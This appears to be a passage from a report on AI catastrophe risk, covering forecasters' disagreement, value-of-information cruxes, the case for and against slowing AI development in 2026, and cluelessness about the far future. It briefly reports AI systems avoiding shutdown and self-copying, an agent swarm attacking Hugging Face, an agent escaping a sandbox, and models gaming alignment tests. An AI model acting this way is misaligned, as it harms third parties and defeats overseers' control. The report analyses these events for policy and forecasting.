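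Some governments have chosen measures whose usefulness depends less on whether AI helps novices. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline in Homeland Security News Wire. Checks on such orders can stop novices and experts, whether or not they use AI.

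## Can near-term evidence settle how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe?

Nobody can observe today whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and anyone who waits to find out will learn the answer too late to use it. Researchers have therefore looked for events in the next few years that should make people more or less worried. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people who disagreed strongly about the danger to find questions about such events. The participants forecast that the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow their disagreement by only about a twentieth. That figure reflects what 22 people expected to learn from single questions, so it is weaker evidence about how much several years of research could narrow the disagreement.

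### A disagreement that survived discussion

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity in the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other threat, and least about nuclear war.

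Some readers blamed the format. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never been properly introduced to the arguments about AI and could not absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

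The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, whom it expected to give more than 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Sceptics had more to read, including a series of essays arguing for concern. Participants debated on an online forum and in paired video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view.

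The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Most definitions are broader and include any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Under Rosenberg and colleagues' definition, a world in which AI permanently ruled a large and productive human population would not count.

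| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence came partly from events outside the project. GPT-4 had just appeared, and politicians and the public were beginning to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited that reaction. One went from 60 to 30 percent, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely.

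Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the rest of the disagreement. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed a gap. Sceptics stressed that extinction requires many things to go wrong, but their account of the concerned side left out its reply that survival requires many things to go right. Because that reply directly answers the sceptics' argument, they may have understood the other side less well than the survey suggests.

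### Scoring a question

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. They turned the most promising into 33 forecasting questions, nearly all due to be answered by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each, except for four that got about an hour. For each crux, they estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and how likely a catastrophe would be if it was. The researchers then calculated how likely each person would have to think a catastrophe was if the answer was no.

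They scored the cruxes in two ways. Their value of information measures how much an answer would change one person's belief on average. This differs from the measure in decision theory, which counts an answer only if it improves a choice. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* a yes to the crux. The uncertainty in a probability *p* is its entropy,

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

and the following formula reproduces the published scores:

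$$VOI = H(P(U)) - P(C)\,H(P(U \mid C)) - P(\neg C)\,H(P(U \mid \neg C))$$

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. She sees a 35 percent chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her estimate would rise to 28 percent if this happens and fall to 15.7 percent if it doesn't. Her uncertainty is 0.72 bits now and would average 0.71 bits after she learns the answer. Learning the answer would therefore remove about 2 percent of her uncertainty on average, which makes this one of the more informative questions for the concerned group.

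The percentages understate how large the changes would seem to a decision-maker. The median concerned participant's single best crux removed about 5 percent of the uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues compare this to a risk estimate of 25 percent that has a one-in-five chance of falling to about 6 percent and otherwise rises to about 30 percent. A government that cut its estimate from 25 to 6 percent might well change its plans.

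The value of discrimination measures how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they both knew the answer to a question. It is negative if they would disagree more.

### One point out of twenty-three

The strongest crux by this measure was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a test. The researchers calculated the value of discrimination for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median pair had the aliases Blake and Yael.

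| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers weight the two outcomes using the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives a 22.2 percent chance of a yes. They report that the gap would shrink on average by 1.22 points, or 5.35 percent, to 21.48 points. They calculated the percentage on a logarithmic scale and then applied it to the gap in points. Weighting the two gaps directly gives 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points, a reduction of about one point.

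Most of this convergence would come from Yael growing less worried. After a no, Yael's estimate would fall and Blake's would barely change. After a yes, both estimates would rise, but Yael's would rise much further, so the gap in percentage points would widen.

The average change in the gap also depends on whose forecast about METR is right. If Yael's 31.5 percent is right, the gap does not shrink on average, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect new evidence to move her in a particular direction. If Blake's 15 percent is right, the gap shrinks by about 1.8 points on average. The expected convergence therefore comes entirely from the possibility that Yael overestimates how likely METR is to find these abilities.

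The answer would reduce disagreement more for some other pairs. Flint and Riley, a sceptic and a concerned participant, were the median pair by this crux's value of information, and the answer would remove 23 percent of their disagreement. Some pairs would disagree as much as before, and a few would disagree more.

### The same fact, different lessons

The medians for several other cruxes show why better information might not bring the groups together. In the last two columns, the first number is the median estimate of the risk after a yes answer, and the second is the median after a no.

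| By 2030 | Chance of yes (sceptics, concerned) | Sceptics' risk estimate, yes / no | Concerned group's risk estimate, yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | 1%, 25% | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5%, 30% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3%, 20% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32.4% |
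| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2%, 11.5% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 40% / 18.9% |
| The United States requires tests before AI systems are deployed | 10%, 80% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 21% / 21% |

For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics looked to superforecasters, while the concerned group looked to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants expected their peers to change their minds only if important new information had emerged. But the median sceptic would ignore a change of mind among alignment researchers, so learning whether one had occurred would widen the disagreement on average, by about 10 percent for the median pair.

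Some subjects often raised in public arguments about AI turned out not to affect participants' estimates. For example, the median participant in each group would not change their estimate if US economic growth averaged 4 percent or more between 2023 and 2030. Faster growth could mean that AI is powerful, which worries some people, or that companies have learned to control it well enough to profit from it.

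A question about much faster growth had the same ambiguity. The concerned group's median estimate was a 43 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070, and the sceptics' was 2 percent. Both groups were split on what such growth would mean for the risk. Ten participants said the risk would be higher, eight said lower, and four said it would make no difference. Better growth forecasts could therefore still leave these participants disagreeing about whether to be more worried.

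### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population because of AI, and very low human well-being. The table shows the median estimate of the chance that at least one of these would happen in each period.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
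| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to more than 30 percent because each is a median from a separate question. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the main lesson of the work is that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. The agreement is weaker than the totals suggest, since two people can both say 30 percent when one means extinction and the other means a long period of misery.

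Much of the dispute, however, is about timing. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 percent, and the concerned group 88 percent, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median date at which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group. The sceptics expected that people would still have to do many important tasks and that robots would lag behind software, and they thought societies might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely.

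The groups also disagreed about what goals advanced AI would have. Concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced AI would probably develop goals for which killing people was either the aim or an acceptable consequence. Sceptics thought such goals were possible but saw no reason to expect them more than others. Experiments on current models can show whether dangerous goals appear now, but both sides would still have to judge whether the results apply to far more capable systems.

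Some of the disagreement goes beyond AI. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived. Concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the institute's summary thought they had to, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument that fails to persuade people with good forecasting records probably isn't good enough.

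In the 2022 tournament, people who rated the risk from AI higher also tended to rate the risks from biology and nuclear weapons higher, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Part of the disagreement about AI risk may therefore come from how much people expect disasters in general, which new facts about AI would not change much.

### Do better forecasters worry more?

Even if near-term evidence can't show directly how large the risk is, it might show whose estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with the forecasts from its 2022 tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall. Yet the median expert had put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause at 6 percent, and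 the median superforecaster at 1 percent. The two groups' records therefore give no strong reason to prefer either estimate, though the more accurate individuals within each group could still lean toward a higher or lower one.

On the AI questions, however, both groups underestimated progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on MATH and MMLU, which test mathematics and general knowledge, and on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. Superforecasters expected the first AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it came in 2025.

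This should make people a little more doubtful of the sceptics' timelines, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters from that tournament. It is weaker evidence about the risk itself, because someone can be wrong about how soon a model will pass a mathematics test and still be right that killing everyone is very hard.

### How far to trust the small number

The study leaves open the possibility that near-term evidence could settle the matter. It had only 11 people on each side, so chance could explain much of the ranking of cruxes, though a handful of the top ones held up when the researchers checked for this. The institute also chose the participants because they disagreed, and a group with moderate views might learn more from the same questions.

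The institute did not ask what participants would think if several cruxes came true together. If ten independent cruxes each removed 5 percent of the remaining gap, together they would remove about 40 percent. The real figure would be lower because the cruxes overlap. For example, if METR finds that models can copy themselves, it is also more likely that AI writes and deploys its own software.

A rare finding would also affect the sceptics much more than the averages show. If METR found the three abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. A second, independent finding of equal strength would raise it to about 9 percent. The expected change is small because the median sceptic gave METR's finding a probability of only 1 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate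 above 1 percent. The sceptics' forecast that evidence will rarely move them is therefore partly a restatement of their view that AI is safe, and it could be wrong for the same reasons.

The result also concerns people who had already made up their minds. A minister who finds both groups equally credible would learn much more. The concerned group's median forecast gave METR's finding 25 times the probability that the sceptics' did. If METR reports the abilities, the minister's confidence in the concerned group should rise from 50 to 96 percent. If it does not, that confidence should fall to 43 percent. Using the groups' own conditional estimates, the minister's estimate of the risk would rise from about 12 percent to 24 percent in the first case and fall to 10 percent in the second. This assumes that whoever is right about METR is also more likely to be right about 2100. The institute calls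 that an open question, and the scores from its earlier tournament give the assumption little support.

The wording of a question matters too. Both groups thought it was important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown whatever their final goals, but a question about published demonstrations of this had no value for the median person in either group. Some participants said such demonstrations would be too easy to produce, and one said the forecast depended entirely on who judged them. The METR question has a similar problem. James, another sceptic, objected that models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the discovery would probably make people improve their safeguards. An AI agent that broke out of a test environment would demonstrate part of what the question covers, but an evaluator would still have to conclude that models have all three abilities.

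The participants also proposed their cruxes in 2023, when they had just begun to see what GPT-4 could do. One crux was whether AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, which the sceptics rated 20 percent likely and the concerned group 10 percent. Neither group expected the answer to change its estimate of the risk much. The concerned group's median estimate was 20 percent if AI solved such problems and about 24 percent if it did not, while the sceptics' median estimates in the same two cases were 0.12 and 0.10 percent. AI could therefore solve these problems by 2030 and the two groups would still disagree almost as much as before.

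Better cruxes may exist, and the institute has invited people to propose them. It could also check the sceptics' best crux directly by asking the superforecasters again each year how likely AI is to cause extinction. Their answers would show whether events since 2023 have changed their estimates, but not whether any change was justified.

Most of the answers are due in 2030. That is early enough for someone who expects AI to overtake humans in 2045, but too late for someone who expects it in 2028 and wants to know which safety rules to adopt before then. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 at 1 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 32 percent. But some decisions can be made without knowing the probability. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should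 bring the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

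## Would slowing AI development make things better or worse?

People who agree that AI could cause a catastrophe can still disagree about whether slowing it down would help. A slowdown gives careful developers more time to make their systems safe, but it may also let less careful ones catch up. Researchers can measure some of the relevant facts, such as how far rivals lag. The rest depends on how companies and governments respond, and the leading developers held back their own work several times in 2026, which provides some evidence.

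"Slowing" can mean several policies. A company can postpone training its next model, stop using AI for some of its research, or finish a model and keep it from the public. A government can limit computing power or require a waiting period between models. Withholding a finished model protects the public from misuse, but the company can still use it to build the next one.

### Why more time might help

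In 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic changed his mind about slowing AI development. He argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also cites the July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that is no better aligned could take over the entire internet. If he is right, the deadline for deciding on some safeguards falls between March and September 2027.

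He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, and he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve, and he believes that one or two extra years spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, an extra month of safety work is worth more the closer models are to being dangerous.

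Extra time would also help institutions and researchers. For example, if AI had progressed half as fast, the results of the laboratory trial of novices would have taken twice as long to become outdated.

A leading company that slows down may also take some pressure off the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits that being ahead accelerates the field, but thinks a leader can also move its rivals toward better safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic's race to the front makes others race too, and that its safety practices are not yet good enough to justify this.

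### Why it might backfire

The main objection to a slowdown is that other developers would carry on. President Trump made a version of this argument in September 2026, two days after Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). In November he said that AI builders who could not get approval for data centres in the United States would go elsewhere (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'*).

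Another objection is that if a law stops companies from training larger models but they stockpile chips, the first model after the law expires can be much larger than the last one before it. Progress that would have come in small steps then comes in one jump, which gives people less time to notice problems and adapt. The same can happen if researchers keep improving their methods in small experiments.

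A slowdown may also use up political support. If a government imposes one and nothing goes wrong, opponents can call it unnecessary, even though a successful slowdown would have the same result. The government might then lack the votes for another one when the danger is greater. Some lawmakers already think slowing is too weak a response. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A modest law could make such a ban harder to pass by persuading voters that Congress had dealt with the problem.

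### Asking practitioners in 2023

Funders had to choose between such goals well before 2026. Open Philanthropy commissioned the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* from Rethink Priorities, a think tank, which sent it to 229 people it considered knowledgeable about AI governance aimed at the long-term future. An intermediate goal, such as slowing down the leading developers, is more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention.

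Rethink Priorities first shared a summary of the results on request, and later linked to it but asked readers to follow a policy on sharing the information. The findings about which goals divided respondents therefore probably circulated mostly among people already working on these questions.

Surveys like this can hide disagreement about whether a goal is helpful or harmful. Suppose ten people rate a goal from −5 (very harmful) to +5 (very helpful). The average is 0 if all ten answer 0, and also if five answer −5 and five answer +5. The funder can ignore the goal in the first case, but in the second, half the field thinks funding it would make things worse, and finding out which half is right could be very valuable. A survey cannot settle that, because it measures only what practitioners believe.

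### What decides the sign

A simple model shows what the two sides would have to find out. Suppose a careful developer is ahead and would cause a catastrophe with probability *r* at its present pace. If it slows down and still reaches dangerous levels of ability first, the probability falls to *r*′. But slowing down creates a probability *q* that a less careful rival gets there first, in which case the probability of catastrophe is *R*. The slowdown lowers the total risk if

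$$(1-q)\,r' + q\,R < r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{r-r'}{R-r'}$$

The table shows how large *q* can be before slowing down does more harm than good, if *r* is 20 percent. All the numbers are invented.

| | Rival's risk *R* is 25% | Rival's risk *R* is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time cuts the leader's risk to 16% | 44% | 17% |
| Extra time cuts the leader's risk to 10% | 67% | 33% |

Someone who thinks safety work is slow and rivals are reckless should oppose a slowdown that has even a 20 percent chance of letting a rival win. If they instead think safety work is fast and rivals are nearly as careful as the leader, they should accept a slowdown with a 60 percent chance of letting a rival win.

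The threshold stays the same if all three risks are a hundred times smaller. A sceptic who puts them at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 percent gets the same 33 percent threshold as a worried person who puts them at 20, 10 and 40 percent. The sceptical and concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study could therefore agree that a slowdown would make catastrophe less likely. They would still disagree about whether the lower risk was worth delaying medical cures and economic growth, a judgment that depends partly on how much risk people should accept.

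The model leaves out the stockpile and treats rivals as if they never slow down. The next table breaks the question down further.

| Sub-question | What could answer it | Does it depend on rivals' choices? |
|---|---|---|
| How far do rivals lag now? | Comparing scores and release dates | Hardly |
| How much does extra time improve safety? | Testing models and security before and after a delay | No |
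| How much computing power would pile up? | Records of chip purchases | Partly |
| Are rivals less careful? | Inspections by outsiders with access | Partly |
| Would rivals slow down too? | Their past behaviour, then waiting to see | Entirely |
| Would political support run out? | Polls and votes, mostly afterwards | Mostly |

### How far behind are the rivals?

Researchers have made some progress on the first of these for China. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, collects the estimates in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months to that gap because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

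The gap would be larger if Chinese companies could not learn from American ones. They train models on the outputs of American models (distillation), buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and pick up techniques that others have tested. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation closes about half of that lead.

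These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of time, one doubling adds a little over three months. If the United States halved the computing power its companies use for AI development, the lead from computing power would shrink from 13 months to a little under 10. If Chinese companies still recovered 6.5 months by distillation, the remaining lead would be about three months. If they instead recovered half of the lead, about five months would remain. The United States would stay ahead in both cases, but the conversion from computing power to months is based on past trends, and nobody has tested it by halving a country's computing power.

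The same conversion gives a rough estimate of the jump in progress after a pause. If companies' chip stocks doubled during a one-year ban on larger training runs, the extra chips would add about three months of progress all at once when the ban ended. If the stocks quadrupled, the jump would be about six and a half months. With stocks doubling each year, a six-week delay would add about 11 days. Stockpiling is therefore a serious objection to long halts that don't restrict chip purchases, but a weak objection to delays like those of 2026.

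If American companies only delayed releases, China might not catch up at all. ChinaTalk reasons that if Chinese companies gain about six months from following American ones, delaying releases by another six months would deprive them of roughly six months of new models to learn from. American companies are also trying to stop distillation directly. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects them to find workarounds. If the measures keep working, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown in the United States would do less to slow China because Chinese progress would depend less on American progress.

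ChinaTalk concludes that slowing down is more compatible with keeping the American lead than many people think, so the United States might be able to regulate without an agreement with China. A country that is seven months ahead can delay somewhat and stay ahead even if its rival does not slow down. The decision to regulate would then depend less on forecasting what the Chinese government will do.

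A single company has much less room to slow down. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week pause would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

### What the delays of 2026 bought

Anthropic made the case against slowing down part of its own policy in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

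Both leading companies still paused some work later that year. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

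On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety projects. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) notes that no incident had prompted the delay, unlike OpenAI's pause in September. Anyone using Anthropic's February policy to predict its behaviour in November would probably have been wrong.

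A hundred people working for six weeks do about 12 person-years of work. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 27 percent in those six weeks. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the hundred people achieve, and the delay will not end until January 2027.

Anthropic could measure some progress on its stated aims, which are better security for the model's weights and better alignment. For security, it could hire the same outside team to try to steal the weights before and after the delay. Alignment is harder to measure, because a model that behaves better in tests may only have become better at passing them. Even a clear improvement would not show what the delay achieved, since Anthropic moved staff at the same time and could have done so without a delay. To separate the effect of a delay from that of moving staff, a company would have to publish its safety targets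 before the delay and report how much of the work could only be done while training was stopped.

Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposes that a law might require 60 to 90 days. If companies build each model with the help of the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait allows four. The rule would cause little delay while a generation takes many months, but it would be a strict limit if AI research became fast enough for the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky expected. It would limit the whole field only if it applied to every company.

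### What rivals did

The events of 2026 are weaker evidence about how rivals affect one another than they seem. In August, Siegler compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers may not overtake, although the companies had no formal agreement (*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, 2026). Several companies did hold back at about the same time, but they had all just learned of the Hugging Face incident and may have been responding to that rather than to one another.

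The response to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators is better evidence that one company can influence another. These are outside experts with the same access as employees, whom he promised to admit in September. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Altman backed the proposal and said OpenAI would adopt it too. But a company gives up little of its lead by admitting evaluators, so this does not show that rivals would copy a delay that gave up much more. Musk also endorsed the call to slow down, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

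Governments responded differently. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports Trump's view that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) attributes the refusal to rivalry with China and expects no significant legislation before a major incident. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. A country that is behind can suspect that a proposal to slow both countries is a trick.

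Yet the White House accepted checks that fall short of a slowdown. Six companies signed its voluntary accord in late September, and on 3 December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Amodei's call may have helped bring this about, or the summer's incidents may have been enough without it. Either way, political support remained three months after Trump refused to slow down. Anthropic's next model will begin training about when the controls are due, rather than two months earlier.

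### Why a forecast can change the outcome

No study can show today whether OpenAI would match a six-month delay by Anthropic, because OpenAI has not decided. Its decision will depend partly on what it expects others to do, and forecasts can influence those expectations. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for how good each outcome is for one of two companies facing the same choice.

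| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 2 | 1 |

If *p* is the probability that the rival slows, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so the company should slow if *p* is more than one half. Suppose a respected forecaster publishes an estimate of *p* and both companies believe it. If the estimate is 60 percent, both slow, and if it is 40 percent, both race. Either way, the outcome would seem to support the forecast, so the forecaster's record could never show which estimate was correct before publication.

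The result changes if racing while the rival slows is worth 4 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 1 + 3*p*, which is always more than the 3*p* from slowing, so both companies race whatever anyone forecasts. Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI wins implies that the real payoffs look like this. Amodei argues that they do not, because a company gains very little by winning with a system it cannot control. Research on how dangerous the systems are can therefore affect whether companies cooperate, even though it cannot predict their choices directly.

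A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. If Amodei's warning about a takeover of the internet leads companies to build better safeguards and no takeover happens, the warning will look mistaken partly because companies acted on it.

Conditional questions avoid some of this trouble. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included everyone. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but that reason would not apply if those states paused too. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, would remain. His answer would show how much of the disagreement is about other people's choices and how much is about AI itself.

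Companies can also make their choices easier for rivals to observe. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and the company wants to measure progress by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. If companies tested their models on the same text and published the scores, each could see whether the others were slowing down. OpenAI has begun to publish its own scores, but it has not said where the first limit should be or who would enforce it.

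OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Embedded evaluators could tell it whether they do, since Amodei intends them to verify commitments to slow down. Mowshowitz reports that companies have so far given these evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a problem for any agreement to slow down, because a company's pace is among the secrets it most wants to keep from its rivals.

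## Is reducing the risk of AI catastrophe good for the far future?

Suppose that a safety programme, or a slowdown that rivals match, makes an AI catastrophe less likely. Nobody in this debate denies that this is good for people alive today. But some funders want to count everyone their money affects, including people, animals and perhaps conscious machines that will exist millions of years from now. Many of these funders belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. If the future is long and every being in it counts equally, most of the good or harm from the programme or slowdown will come long after everyone alive today has died.

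Preventing an existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of humanity's prospects, makes the far future better only if those prospects are better than whatever would replace them. Human descendants might take tyranny or factory farming to other planets, and an AI civilisation might be better or worse than theirs. Nobody will see the outcome in time to use it, and no trial can reproduce the next million years. Of the eight questions, this is the one research is least likely to be able to answer.

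### Reasons on both sides

Every act has effects that nobody can foresee. Stopping to help a stranger changes whom both of you meet that day, and after a few generations it changes who exists. Someone who exists because you stopped could become a dictator, but so could someone who would have existed if you had walked on. You have no reason to expect the unknown effects to be worse if you help than if you don't, so they cancel out, and you should help.

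In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves contrasted such cases with what she called complex cluelessness, where there are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one act would be systematically better than those of another, some reasons to think they would be systematically worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other. Giving out mosquito nets is an example. The nets save children's lives, but they also change the size of the population, which affects economic growth, the pace of technology, the number of farmed animals and perhaps the risk of human extinction. Unlike the effects of the chance meeting with the stranger, each of these is the subject of arguments that point in different directions.

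Andreas Mogensen, then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, drew out the consequences in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2020). He assumed that someone in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a set *P* of probability assignments instead of one. He combined this with the maximality rule, under which act *A* is better than act *B* only if it has the higher expected value on every assignment in the set:

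$$A \succ B \iff \mathbb{E}_p[U(A)] > \mathbb{E}_p[U(B)] \ \text{ for every } p \in P$$

He concluded that many rankings that effective altruists had proposed lose their support, including the ranking of mosquito nets above granting the wishes of sick children. He was also doubtful about efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI or engineered viruses. He wrote that there is no good evidence that these efforts achieve their ultimate aim, and that none is on its way.

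In the invented example from the report's first section, an action was worth between −10 and +14, depending on the probability one accepted that it would help rather than harm. Doing nothing was worth 0. Under the maximality rule, neither option is better than the other. They are not equally good either, because then a small extra benefit would make the action better. Adding a benefit of 1 would shift the action's range to −9 to +15, and neither option would be better even then.

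### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who shares the impartial outlook, thinks there is a more basic problem than conflicting reasons. In a series of posts in 2025, he argued that people are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions. They have never thought of some, and they have only a rough idea of others. *Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) restates the argument as three premises.

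The normative premise is that a person is justified in preferring *A* to *B* on impartial grounds only if they have some reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences of both acts, would rate *A* higher. A good rule of thumb that favours *A* can justify the preference only if there is reason to think that the rule tracks those consequences.

The conceptual premise is that if someone's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no argument that their idealised self would rate *A* as better than, worse than or equal to the alternative. DiGiovanni intends this to rule out informal best guesses about which act is better, as well as exact expected values.

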